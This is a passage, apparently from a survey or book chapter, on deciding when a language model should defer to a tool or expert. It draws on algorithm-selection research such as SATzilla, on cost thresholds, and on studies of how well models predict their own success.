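*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem for a language model that can pass questions to experts who are always right but have limited time. The model answers each question 20 times, and its confidence level is the share of answers that match the most common one. A router decides which questions to hand over, and has to learn how accurate the model is at each confidence level. It uses a cautious lower estimate of that accuracy, which starts at zero, so it hands over questions at an unfamiliar level until it has enough evidence that the model is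 reliable there. If the router used the observed accuracy instead, a few lucky answers early on could make it stop handing over questions at that level, and it would then never get the expert answers needed to correct the estimate.

The measure of success is the extra loss compared with a router that knows the accuracies from the start. On MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, agreement among a model's answers was a poor guide to accuracy. Even when all 20 of Qwen3-4B's answers to a question agreed, they were right only 79% of the time. A router that took the level of agreement as the chance of being right had 20 to 65 times the extra loss of the best learning algorithm. On two sets of mathematics problems, where agreement was more informative, this router was competitive with the basic version of that algorithm.

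The experiments also show how a queue lowers the accuracy below which a model should hand over. The penalty for an expert review was a quarter of the penalty for an error, so Chow's rule would set this threshold at 0.75. But each question sent for review also delays the ones behind it. With this delay included, the researchers' formula gives a threshold of at most 0.69, which falls further as the queue grows. The same reasoning applies to a slow solver that many users share.

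### Agents and mistakes that cannot be undone

An agent, a model that carries out a task in several steps, makes a routing decision at every step, and a mistake can affect all later ones. In their survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) point out that handing over is most valuable before an irreversible action. They add that two runs can be equally likely to fail even though a simple question would prevent the failure in one and nothing would prevent it in the other. A threshold on the risk of failure treats both runs the same way.

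The cost rule can take this into account if L varies from step to step. Suppose an agent is preparing an invoice, with q = 0.98 and c = 1 for each calculation. While the invoice is a draft, an error might cost 5 to correct, so the agent should use the calculator when p is below 0.78. Once an error would reach the customer and cost 100, the threshold rises to 0.97.

The value of a call also depends on the rest of the task. Suppose a wrong step ruins the task, and S is the chance that the rest of the task succeeds after a correct step. A call then raises the chance of success by (q − p) × S, so it is worth making when (q − p) × S > c/L. If a call raises the chance of a correct step by 20 percentage points and c/L is 0.01, S has to be above 5%. When a run has already gone wrong, a call may not be worth making even if the step is very uncertain.

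Estimating S is harder than estimating p. Lin and colleagues show that perfectly calibrated confidence in each step isn't enough to estimate S. Suppose a task needs two steps to succeed, and each succeeds half the time. If the steps always succeed or fail together, the task succeeds half the time. If one succeeds exactly when the other fails, the task never succeeds. Multiplying the two confidences gives 25% in both cases.

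*ReDAct* (Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues, 2026) tested handing over individual steps, though to a larger language model rather than a verified tool. A small model proposes each action in a text-based game. If the probabilities it assigned to the words of that action are too low on average, the large model chooses the action instead. The researchers used 100 practice runs to set the threshold, aiming for about five calls to the large model per run.

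In ALFWorld, a game of household tasks, a small model that handed about 15% of its steps to a large one matched the large model's success rate. With Qwen3-80B as the small model and Qwen3-480B as the large one, 400 runs cost $15.39, compared with $52.44 for the large model alone. In MiniGrid, where the agent has to find a key and open a door, Qwen3-80B alone succeeded in 85.5% of runs. With help from GPT-5.2, which reached 99% by itself, it succeeded in 95%. But handing over randomly chosen steps gave 93%, so choosing when to call the large model accounted for only about 2 points of the 9.5-point improvement.

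The signal was also fairly weak. GPT-5.2 judged whether each of 2,411 steps from practice runs in ALFWorld was right or wrong, and the small model's uncertainty about its action separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.68. The calls also came mostly late in a run, which Piatrashyn and colleagues explain by the small model growing more uncertain as an unsuccessful run goes further off course. Its uncertainty therefore triggers many calls when S is already low, but none when it makes an early mistake with confidence.

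## Predicting need from features of the problem

The cost rule depends on p, the chance that the unaided answer is right, which a router has to estimate for each new problem. The evidence that is easiest to get is the problem's own features, such as the number of digits to multiply. Computer scientists have worked on a similar prediction since the 1970s to choose among programs that solve the same problems at very different speeds.

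### Rice's model

Rice (1975), in *The Algorithm Selection Problem*, gave this choice the form that the field still uses, usually citing the 1976 version. The *problem space* contains every problem that might arrive, and the *algorithm space* contains the programs available to solve it. A *performance measure* scores each program on each problem, for example by its running time. The *feature space* contains short descriptions of problems, usually lists of numbers. The *selection mapping* takes a description and returns a program, and the aim is to find a mapping that gives good performance. Routing fits this model with only two "programs":

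| Part of the model | Choosing a solver | Deciding whether to call a calculator |
|---|---|---|
| Problem space | Logical formulas | Multiplication problems |
| Feature space | Numbers of variables and conditions | Numbers of digits |
| Algorithm space | Several solvers | Answering alone, calling the calculator |
| Performance measure | Running time | Cost of errors and calls |
| Selection mapping | Run the solver with the shortest predicted time | Call when the numbers are long |

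Kotthoff (2012), in *Algorithm Selection for Combinatorial Search Problems*, notes that Rice's basic model had no features and that adding them often makes selection feasible. But features also limit a selector, because it must treat problems with the same features alike. For example, 126 × 82 and 127 × 82 have the same digit score, so a router for GPT-5.2 that uses only this score will either fail to call the tool for 127 × 82, where it is needed, or call it unnecessarily for 126 × 82. Rice called the choice of features one of the "most important, yet nebulous" parts of the problem.

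### Choosing a solver without running it

Much of the evidence on selection comes from propositional satisfiability, or SAT. Solving a SAT problem means determining whether the variables in a logical formula can be set to true or false so that the formula is true. The formula is usually a list of conditions called clauses, such as "A is true or B is false". Engineers translate scheduling, planning and hardware-checking problems into this form.

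Solvers differ greatly in which formulas they can handle. *SATzilla* (Xu, Hutter and colleagues, 2008) ran seven solvers with a limit of 1,200 seconds per formula. Of the randomly generated formulas that at least one solver solved, Kcnfs06 solved 81% and Eureka solved 40%. On formulas from industry, Kcnfs06 solved 13% and Eureka solved 84%.

A perfect selector would know how long each solver takes on a formula, but Xu and colleagues point out that nobody can determine this exactly for an arbitrary solver and formula without running the solver. This is the circularity argument again, since a selector that has run every solver to find the fastest one already has the answer. Xu and colleagues therefore built SATzilla, a selector that estimates running times.

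To prepare it, the developers collect formulas similar to those they expect, run every solver on them and record the times. They also compute the features of each formula. The 2007 version had 48, including the number of variables, the number of clauses and the ratio between them. Others came from trial runs of a second or less, which measure how much early progress a simple solving method makes. The developers left out features that took long to compute and allowed 60 seconds in total for the rest.

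They then fit a separate model for each solver to predict the logarithm of its running time. They use the logarithm because running times on formulas of the same size can range from milliseconds to weeks. The prediction is a weighted sum of features and products of features, with the weights w chosen to minimise

Σ (yᵢ − w·φᵢ)² + δ‖w‖²,

where yᵢ is the logarithm of the running time on training formula i, φᵢ is the list of features and products for that formula, and δ is a small constant that discourages large weights.

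Runs that hit the time limit complicate this step because their true length is unknown. The developers first record each one as 1,200 seconds and fit the model. They then replace those values with the model's estimate of how long each run would have lasted, given that it exceeded the limit, and refit until the estimates stabilize. Predictions were significantly worse when these runs were dropped or treated as finished at 1,200 seconds.

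Running-time predictions also improve when it is known in advance whether the formula is satisfiable, but the solver is run to find that out. SATzilla therefore uses a classifier to estimate the probability that the formula is satisfiable from the same features. It uses this estimate to combine two running-time models, one trained on satisfiable formulas and one on unsatisfiable ones.

Such guesses can be quite accurate. In *Revisiting SATZilla Features in 2024*, Shavit and Hoos (2024) trained a classifier on updated versions of these features and tested it on competition formulas with known answers. They report that it was right on 86.6% of the 2022 formulas and 92.5% of the 2023 ones. That is accurate enough to help choose a solver, but the classifier doesn't replace the solver, which can supply a satisfying assignment that anyone can check.

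### What happens when a formula arrives

The 2011 version added a step that decides whether to compute the full features at all. Xu, Hutter and colleagues, in *Evaluating Component Solver Contributions to Portfolio-Based Algorithm Selectors*, describe the procedure for a new formula:

1. SATzilla reads off very cheap features, such as the numbers of variables and clauses. A classifier uses them to predict whether computing the full set of 115 features will take more than 500 seconds, a tenth of the time allowed for the formula.
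2. If so, SATzilla runs a *backup solver*, the one that did best on training formulas whose features took too long to compute.
3. Otherwise, it briefly runs up to two *pre-solvers*, which deal with easy formulas before any time goes into the full features.
4. If the formula is still unsolved, SATzilla computes the full features. It switches to the backup solver if this fails or takes too long.
5. It uses the features to choose a solver, which runs for the remaining time.

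Pre-solvers can solve a large share of the problems. In the 2007 version, one solved 47.8% of the random formulas within five seconds.

The 2011 version also replaced running-time predictions with votes. For every pair of solvers, 99 decision trees vote on which will do better, and the system runs the solver that wins the most pairs. During training, each formula is weighted by the difference in performance between the two solvers, so a wrong choice between two equally good solvers carries no penalty. In the cost rule, too, the loss from a wrong decision depends on how far apart the options are. A router with one model and one tool has only one pair to compare.

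SATzilla can use elaborate features because it has 5,000 seconds for each formula. On industrial formulas, computing these features took 158.5 seconds on average. A calculator multiplies two numbers almost instantly, so a router for a calculator has to use features that take almost no time to compute, such as the number of digits.

### How much of the possible gain selectors achieve

SATzilla first entered the international SAT competition in 2003, when it came second in two categories and third in another. It won five medals, three of them gold, in 2007 and again in 2009. Its developers stayed out of the main contest in 2011 to avoid discouraging work on new solvers. From 2013 the competition excluded programs that explicitly combine more than two solvers, as Bischl, Kerschke and colleagues (2015) report in *ASlib*.

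Medals show that a selector can beat individual solvers, but not how close it comes to choosing perfectly. Researchers measure this using two reference points. The *single best solver* is the one with the best average performance over all the problems. The *virtual best solver* is an imaginary selector that always picks the best solver for each problem. The share of the gap that a selector closes is

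(selector − single best) / (virtual best − single best).

A selector scores 0 if it matches the single best solver, 1 if it is perfect, and below 0 if it does worse than the single best solver. In the 2011 competition, the winner on industrial formulas solved 71.7% of them, and the virtual best solver would have solved 84.7%. SATzilla solved 75.3%, so it closed 3.6 of the 13.0 percentage points between them, or 28% of the gap. It closed 53% of the gap on handmade formulas and 90% on random ones. Xu and colleagues caution that the comparison isn't fair, because SATzilla could use solvers and training data that the winners didn't have.

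Bischl and colleagues report that in one track of the 2014 competition, the best of 35 solvers solved 77% of 300 formulas, while a perfect choice of solver for each formula would have solved 92%, or about 45 more formulas. *Automated Algorithm Selection*, a 2018 survey by Kerschke, Hoos and colleagues, reports that leading selectors had closed between 25% and 96% of the gap between the best single solver and a perfect choice, depending on the set of problems and solvers.

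Newer results vary just as widely. Shavit and Hoos trained a selector to choose among the ten best solvers from each year's competition. It closed 15% of the gap for 2022 and 66% for 2023. All ten 2022 solvers had names marking them as versions of one program, Kissat, so there may have been little to gain from choosing between them. The 2022 formulas were also larger, which makes the features slower to compute.

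With the feature program from 2012, the same kind of selector closed only 1% and 53%. For more than a fifth of the 2023 formulas, the old program could not compute even the simplest features within the time limit, partly because formulas have grown. A router that relies on features can therefore get worse over time even if nobody changes it.

Selection has also worked on other problems. *Graph Neural Network-based Algorithm Selection for the Traveling Salesman Problem* (2026) studies selection among programs that look for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. In its two main results for trip length, the selectors closed 73% and 66% of the gap. They did less well at picking the top-ranked program, closing 48% of the gap in rank with a 60-second limit. On SAT, *GraphBench* (2025) found that selection helps more when the time limit is longer, because computing the features then takes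 a smaller share of the total time.

### The same measure for a model and a tool

A router can be compared with always answering alone, always calling the tool, and choosing perfectly between the two. If the tool is always right, always calling it is as accurate as choosing perfectly, so a router can improve on that policy only by making fewer calls. The measure therefore has to count calls as well as errors.

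The router from the earlier example made 270 calls on 1,000 problems and missed 10 of the 100 that needed the tool. If a call costs 1, the total costs are as follows.

| Cost of an error | Never call | Always call | Router | Perfect selector | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,270 | 100 | −30% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 370 | 100 | 70% |
| 2 | 200 | 1,000 | 290 | 100 | −90% |

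With the same decisions, the router closes 70% of the gap when an error is weighted 10 times as heavily as a call, but does worse than no router when the weight is 2 or 100. It is worth using only when the weight is between 3 and 73. A developer can adjust the router's threshold as the weight changes, but should still compare the result with always calling the tool and never calling it.

SATzilla's results also don't show that misses can be rare. When SATzilla chooses badly, the solver usually runs out of time, which is easy to notice, but when a router wrongly lets a model answer alone, the user gets a wrong answer that may look right.

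### Undecidability

Guo (2003), in *Algorithm Selection for Sorting and Probabilistic Inference*, uses Rice's theorem to argue that no program can solve the algorithm selection problem in general. (The theorem is named after the logician H. G. Rice, not the John Rice who formulated the selection problem.) According to the theorem, if a property concerns what programs compute, and some programs have it but others don't, no program can determine for every program whether it has that property.

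The halting problem gives a more direct proof that no selector can always determine whether program A will finish before program B on a given input. If B never finishes, such a selector would answer "yes" exactly when A finishes. It could therefore determine, for every program and input, whether the program will finish, and Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do that.

This result holds only if there is no time limit. Guo's formal definition of the problem includes a number of steps, T, and that version is decidable because one can run the program for T steps and see what happens. Developers normally limit how much text a model may write and how long a solver may run. A router also handles only one model and a few tools, while the proof concerns all possible programs. So undecidability doesn't prevent reliable routing. The practical obstacle is that settling the question can require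 the very run the router is meant to avoid.

In an argument about search programs, Guo also defines a program's performance on a problem as the amount of information the program contains about the problem, which no program can compute in general. But a developer can measure performance without knowing that amount, by running the program and recording its time and results. Guo himself later trained selectors on experimental data.

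### No free lunch

In the 1990s, Wolpert and Macready proved that all search algorithms perform equally well on average over all possible problems. People often cite these "no-free-lunch" theorems to explain why different solvers suit different problems. Kotthoff points out that the theorems would apply to selectors too, so losses on some problems would cancel a selector's gains on others.

Suppose a router has a record of how a model did on practice problems and must predict whether the model will succeed on two new ones. The model could succeed on both, only the first, only the second, or neither. If these four outcomes are equally likely whatever the record contains, any pair of predictions will be right on one of the two problems on average, which is no better than tossing a coin.

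But real failures don't follow this pattern. A model that has failed on every eight-digit product will probably fail on the next one. The theorems show that a router can't learn anything from practice problems without assuming that new problems resemble them, but they don't show that this assumption is false. Kerschke and colleagues point out that the theorem for search strictly applies only if any pattern of scores for the candidate solutions can occur, whereas almost every problem people want to solve has a short description, which rules out most patterns. Kotthoff notes that most of the systems in his survey improved performance.

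### Average performance and the number of practice problems

Worst-case results and good average performance are compatible because they concern different things. Bischl and colleagues define selection for problems i that come from a distribution D. The aim is to find the mapping s with the best value of

E[m(i, s(i))],

the expected performance m of the algorithm that s chooses for problem i. "Every router fails on some problem" and "this router fails on one problem in a thousand" can both be true. The average applies only to problems from D, however. Someone who found the one problem in a thousand and sent it repeatedly would make the router fail every time.

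Developers don't know D and have only a sample of problems from it. If they test K candidate routers on N labelled problems, a standard result known as Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of error. With probability at least 1 − δ, the measured share of wrong decisions is within

√(ln(2K/δ) / (2N))

of the true share for all K routers at once. With 4,000 problems and δ = 0.05, the margin is 2.1 percentage points for a single router, 3.6 for a thousand and 4.7 for a million. Testing more candidates therefore adds little to the margin, but halving it takes four times as many problems.

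A margin of 2 percentage points is too wide to measure rare mistakes. The misses in the example make up only 1% of all problems, so a developer who cares about them needs either many more test problems or a bound designed for rare events.

The formula assumes that the developer listed the candidate routers before looking at the data. *Generalization in portfolio-based algorithm selection* (2020) covers a harder case, where the developer uses the same N training problems to choose both a set of algorithm settings, called a portfolio, and a selector for it. It contrasts this with earlier theory about finding one good setting for all problems. The difference between performance in training and on new problems is at most about

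√((d + κ log t) / N),

leaving out constants and some logarithmic factors. Here d measures the complexity of the selector, κ is the size of the portfolio, and t reflects how complicated the relationship is between an algorithm's settings and its performance. A larger portfolio can contain a better option for each problem, but it also makes it easier to fit chance patterns in the training data. A router for a fixed model and calculator doesn't have to choose a portfolio, so the complexity of the router is the main concern.

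These bounds limit how misleading the training results can be. They don't imply that any router is good, since that depends on whether the features carry enough information about the model's errors.

### Operand length and obscure facts

The number of digits is a good feature for multiplication, probably because longer multiplications have more steps where a mistake can happen. Some logical formulas also have simple features that predict difficulty. Kotthoff describes *phase transitions*, where problems suddenly become harder or easier as a single quantity changes. One group of features related to such a transition alone gave reasonably good predictions for SAT.

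Even a good feature needs a threshold set for each model. A developer who replaces the model can keep counting digits but has to find the number length at which the new model starts making errors.

Features of the wording don't work nearly as well for factual questions. Compare "Where was Marie Curie born?" with "Where was Marie Meurdrac born?" Both questions are about chemists, and they have the same length and grammar. A model is more likely to answer the Curie question correctly, because far more has been written about her than about Meurdrac, who lived in seventeenth-century France. A router could look up how often each name appears in a large collection of text, but this would give only a rough estimate, since a model can learn a rare fact or get a common one wrong. Whether a particular model has learned Meurdrac's birthplace depends on its training, which can't be determined from the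 question.

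## Predicting need from the model's knowledge of itself

The model might hold information that the question lacks, such as whether it has learned Meurdrac's birthplace. The simplest way to get this information is to ask the model, before it answers, how likely it is to succeed. A router could then use the reply as p in the cost rule.

### Estimates before the attempt

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, tried this with 1,140 Python programming tasks from the BigCodeBench benchmark. They asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to estimate their percentage chance of solving each task in one attempt, and warned them that wrongly predicting success would lead to a very serious mistake. The models attempted the tasks separately. The researchers turned off hidden reasoning because a model that reasons before it replies could solve the task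 first, and its estimate would no longer be a prediction.

Every model overestimated its success rate, but most still predicted better than chance which tasks they would solve. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this. Only the Claude models tended to improve at it as their general ability increased, and most of them were still worse at it than several Llama and GPT models.

Overconfidence is the easier of these two faults to correct. If a model solves 60% of the tasks it gives itself a 90% chance of solving, a developer with graded practice tasks can replace 90% with 60%. The correction doesn't change the order in which the model ranks the tasks, so it can't make the model better at telling the tasks it can solve from those it can't.

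Overconfidence has persisted in newer models. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) studied tasks that a model carries out by typing commands into a terminal, such as configuring a system or repairing software. They compared GLM-5.2, a large model with downloadable weights, with two small ones. Each model estimated its chance of success from the task description alone and then made 32 attempts. The table gives success rates in percent and overconfidence (predicted minus true success rate) in percentage points.

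| Model | Success on TBLite | Overconfidence | Success on Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 73 | 13 | 62 | 15 |
| Tmax-9B | 55 | 22 | 32 | 24 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42 | 38 | 22 | 41 |

All three models lowered their estimates on the harder benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.1, but by less than their success rates fell. On one of its tasks, Qwen3.5-9B and GLM-5.2 both estimated an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts (81%), close to its estimate, while Qwen3.5-9B failed all of its attempts.

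Suvarna and colleagues also report Brier scores, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where lower is better. On TBLite, GLM-5.2 scored 0.21 and the small models between 0.30 and 0.40. These scores are poor, because a forecaster who gave every task the model's true average success rate would score about 0.20 for GLM-5.2 and 0.25 for the small models. The models' estimates may still rank tasks usefully, but a router shouldn't use them as probabilities without correcting them first.

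### Decisions based on inflated estimates

Barkan and colleagues also tested whether models learn from their failures and whether their decisions match their estimates. They offered each model nine paid coding contracts, one at a time. Correct code earned $1, incorrect code cost $1, and declining cost nothing. After each contract it accepted, the model learned whether its code had worked, and it could refer to earlier contracts when deciding on the next.

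The tasks came from two groups, 271 that all the original models had solved and 193 that all of them had failed. A sequence of nine tasks from two groups has 2⁹ = 512 possible patterns, and the researchers used each pattern once, so half the tasks in the sequences came from each group. A model that accepted every contract would therefore make an average profit of zero, as would one that declined every contract. A model that judged its own ability perfectly would earn an average of 50 cents per contract.

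Claude Sonnet 3.5 accepted too many contracts at first, but by the fifth it was accepting about half, which is the right share. Its profits rose because it had become more cautious, although it was no better at telling which tasks it could do. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its acceptance rate, and its profit stayed near zero. Every model kept predicting success more than half the time, despite having failed half its tasks.

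The decisions were roughly rational given these estimates. A rational agent accepts a contract only if its estimated chance of success exceeds a threshold, which may depend on how much money the agent has. For each level of wealth, Barkan and colleagues found the threshold that best separated accepted contracts from declined ones. These thresholds correctly predicted nearly all decisions.

The thresholds also show how heavily a model weighs losses. Let u(w) be the value the model places on having w dollars. At the threshold t, accepting and declining are equally good, so

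t × u(w + 1) + (1 − t) × u(w − 1) = u(w).

Suppose a model with no money accepts only when its estimate exceeds 80%. Setting u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1 gives 0.8 + 0.2 × u(−1) = 0, so u(−1) = −4, and losing a dollar matters four times as much as gaining one. All the models were averse to risk in this sense, so a small fall in confidence could greatly reduce the number of contracts a model accepted.

The design probably makes the models look more consistent than they would be elsewhere. Each model wrote its estimate and then its decision on the same line, so the estimate was already in its context when it decided. The prompt also told it to decline any contract it wasn't confident about, which may account for some of the caution. A model that doesn't have to write down an estimate may act differently, and the gap between what a model can predict and what it does is a separate problem.

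### Estimates during a long task

Barkan and colleagues tested whether models judge their chances of success better once they have started work. They used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which a model has to fix a reported problem in existing software. Each of ten models could make up to 70 tool calls per task, and after each call it estimated its chance of eventually succeeding.

All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Only GPT-4o, the weakest of the ten models, became substantially less overconfident. The Sonnet models quickly gained confidence on tasks they would go on to complete, which at first improved their AUROC. But their confidence also gradually rose on tasks they would fail, and their AUROC later fell below its starting value. Most of the OpenAI models got better at ranking tasks by likelihood of success as they worked. Only four of the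 ten models predicted success significantly better after submitting their work than after the first call, and the models that reasoned at length did no better than the others.

For an agent that can call a tool at any step, rising confidence is therefore weak evidence that the work is going well. But several Sonnet models improved when asked to reflect on work they had submitted, so a separate review may be more informative than an estimate made during the task.

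### Guessing and declining

A model can also show that it recognises its limits by declining to answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall from a company that benchmarks AI models, measures this with a hallucination rate:

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted).

The formula leaves out right answers, so the rate describes only what a model does when it fails to answer correctly. If a system searched the web whenever the model declined, the rate would be a rough lower estimate of the system's miss rate. The true miss rate would tend to be higher because models sometimes decline questions they would have got right.

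Leading models differ greatly on this measure. At the end of October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, had a rate of 59%, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Yet only one model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, answered more of the questions correctly than GPT-6.2 Astra.

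The company also publishes a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 54, and Claude Fable 5.1, which got 68% of its answers right, scored 46. From these figures we can estimate how each model handled the questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly answered | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% |
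| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% |

Claude Fable 5.1 answered more questions correctly, but Gemini 4 Carbon would work better with a tool. If a perfect tool took every question that a model didn't fully answer, the system with Gemini 4 Carbon would get 5% of all questions wrong, and the system with Claude Fable 5.1 would get 22% wrong. The Gemini system would call the tool more often, on 37 of every hundred questions instead of 10.

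A model that declines every question has a hallucination rate of zero, so a low rate alone doesn't prove self-knowledge. On an earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis measured the lowest rate, 1%, in MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. The rate can also change quickly between releases. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a fall from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra. The company has since removed questions that had become too easy, so the 51% isn't comparable with GPT-6.2 Astra's 59%.

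In the 2025 paper behind OpenAI's article on hallucination, Kalai and colleagues argue that knowing one's limits can be easier than being accurate. For example, a model that knows no Māori can easily tell that it can't answer a question in Māori. The comparison between Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.1 fits this argument, since the model with less knowledge was better at declining. But a weaker model doesn't always know its limits better, since the weakest model in the terminal tasks was also the most overconfident.

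Incentives probably explain part of the difference. When Artificial Analysis (2025) introduced its test, it argued, as Kalai and colleagues do, that grading without a penalty for wrong answers encourages models to attempt every question. The net score subtracts a point for each wrong answer, so answering raises the expected score when the chance of being right is above 50%. Many routers need a much higher threshold, such as the 97% reached in the invoice example.

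### Whether the judge has to be the model itself

In all these tests, researchers ask a model about itself, which seems natural if each model has private knowledge of its own abilities. But the paid contracts couldn't show such knowledge, because the original models had either all solved or all failed each task. A model could have done well with only a general sense of which tasks are hard. To find out whether a model has knowledge specific to itself, researchers have to compare its predictions about itself with an outsider's.

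In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) made this comparison with two large models, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B. They graded each model's answers to MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions on many subjects. They then trained both models to predict which of Llama's answers were right and, separately, which of Qwen's were. One version of each predictor was given only the question, and the other was also given the answer. The table gives the AUROC of each predictor.

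| Predictor | Llama's success, answer hidden | Qwen's success, answer hidden | Llama's success, answer shown | Qwen's success, answer shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.84 |

When the answers were hidden, Llama was no better than Qwen at predicting Llama's success. Qwen was slightly better than Llama at predicting Qwen's success, but Xiao and colleagues found no consistent advantage for self-prediction across five model families. When the answers were shown, Qwen was clearly better at judging both models. The researchers attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge of the right answers, which helps with checking an answer but helps much less with predicting failure.

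Xiao and colleagues emphasise a different measure, the share of correct predictions. With the answers hidden, Llama correctly predicted its own results 77.6% of the time, and Qwen correctly predicted Llama's 78.2% of the time. But Llama answered about 78% of MMLU questions correctly, so always predicting success would have been about as accurate. The AUROC is better evidence that the predictors learned anything.

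A record of past results mattered more than which model made the prediction. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, a fairly small model, on the graded answers of eight models, including its own. When shown Llama3-70B's answers, it ranked the right ones above the wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.85. Llama3-70B reached only 0.58 when asked, without training, whether its own answers were right. Training on several models' answers also worked better than the same amount of training on the target model's answers alone, partly because the same questions tend to be hard for different models.

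A predictor trained on MMLU ranked answers to TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, as well as one trained on TriviaQA itself, with an AUROC of 0.90 for both. But its probabilities were off by 10.5 percentage points on average, compared with 2.3 for the predictor trained on TriviaQA. The researchers reduced this error to 3.1 points by adjusting the probabilities with 5% of the TriviaQA data, roughly 700 graded answers. A developer who moves a router to a new type of problem may therefore be able to keep the predictor and only recalibrate it.

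Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, found a similar result for behaviour rather than correctness. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict whether a given change to a prompt would change a model's response. They trained each model on data about itself and, separately, on data about the other. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own.

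### How agreement between models hides self-knowledge

These comparisons could miss private knowledge. Suppose two models are both right or both wrong on 80% of questions. Anyone who could perfectly predict the second model's success could use the same predictions for the first and be right 80% of the time, without any information specific to the first. So even if each model knows only about itself, it can still predict the other's success well by predicting its own and assuming the other will do the same.

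Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, designed an experiment to remove this effect. They tested three models of similar size, Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, on three sets of factual questions and two sets of mathematics problems. They recorded each model's internal activations after it received a question and before it wrote anything. They then trained probes, small classifiers that use these activations, to predict whether a particular model would answer correctly. A self-probe uses the activations of the model whose success it predicts, while an external probe uses those of another model.

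On the full sets of questions, the self-probes had no reliable advantage. The models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems, so the researchers repeated the comparison on only the questions where one model was right and the other wrong. They kept the probes they had trained on the full range of questions, because an external probe trained only on the disagreements could have learned to predict the other model's success and reverse that prediction.

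On factual questions, the self-probes now did better in all nine combinations of model and dataset. The advantage is often given as about 5%, which is the share of the remaining room for improvement that the self-probe gains:

(self − external) / (1 − external),

where both terms are AUROCs. In a version of the experiment that also used activations from the larger Qwen-3-32B, the difference in AUROC for the three smaller models was between 0.015 and 0.034, and it was statistically significant in seven of the nine combinations. In mathematics there was no advantage. External probes did as well as self-probes or better.

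The factual advantage was near zero in the network's early layers and largest in the later ones. Ashuach and colleagues think this reflects the model retrieving facts from memory. That would explain why the advantage appears on questions like the one about Meurdrac but not in mathematics, where difficulty depends mostly on the problem.

A self-advantage of this size would help a router little. The published differences and percentages imply that, averaged over layers, the self-probes' AUROCs on these disputed questions were only about 0.5 to 0.6, so even a model's own activations predicted its success poorly there. The test also disadvantages external probes. If the other model's activations indicate that it will answer correctly, a probe will tend to predict success for the target model too, which is always wrong on these questions. The result is good evidence that some private knowledge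 exists, because otherwise nothing would mislead the external probe. But a deployed router receives the full mix of questions, on which the self-probes had no reliable advantage.

Much of what the probes detect seems to be the model's familiarity with the subject. Probes on the model's activations kept between 54% and 75% of their advantage over guessing when each factual question was reduced to its names and nouns. This resembles the early feeling of knowing in people. Familiarity did not help on GSM1K, a set of school word problems, where the AUROC fell to about 0.49, roughly chance, because words such as "savings account" reveal little about how hard the arithmetic is.

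### What an outside predictor needs to know

According to the circularity argument, a model must have the right answer to know whether an answer is wrong. A defender could say the same of outside predictors, since Qwen2.5-72B can answer most MMLU questions itself and may judge Llama's chances of answering correctly by solving the problem first.

An experiment by Ashuach and colleagues makes this reply hard to defend. Besides the three language models, they took activations from an embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers for uses such as search and doesn't write answers. On the full sets of mathematics problems, a probe on the embedding model's output predicted a language model's success as well as a self-probe did. The probe had learned from examples which kinds of problem the language model tends to get wrong, without having to solve any itself.

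Such a predictor needs the tool only in advance, to grade the practice answers. Premise 2 is therefore false as a claim about what routing requires. A system can estimate when the tool is needed without being able to do what the tool does, and without being the model whose errors it predicts.

The estimates may still be too weak for a demanding requirement, such as catching 90% of the problems that need the tool. Xiao and colleagues found an AUROC of about 0.75 with the answers hidden. If the scores of problems that need the tool and of those that don't form two bell curves of equal width, a router with that AUROC would have to send about 63% of the problems that don't need the tool to catch 90% of those that do. In the example of 1,000 problems, of which 100 need the tool, that would mean about 655 calls and ten misses.

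## Deciding how much effort the choice deserves

Every signal a router might use takes some computation. Counting digits takes almost none, but asking a model to estimate its chance of success takes an extra reply, and a probe can run only after the model has read the question. If the signal takes too much computation or is too weak, skipping the prediction and calling the tool every time is more efficient.

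### When calling every time is cheaper

The earlier router sends 270 of 1,000 problems to the tool and misses 10 of the 100 that need it. Suppose the tool always leads to a right answer, each error costs L = 100, and each call costs c. Answering every problem without the tool costs 10,000, and calling it every time costs 1,000c. Using the router costs 270c for calls and 1,000 for the ten misses, plus the cost of running it.

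| Cost of a call | Answer alone | Call every time | Router, if free to run | Most the router is worth per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,270 | 0 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 2,000 | 1,540 | 0.46 |
| 5 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2,350 | 2.65 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 3,700 | 6.30 |
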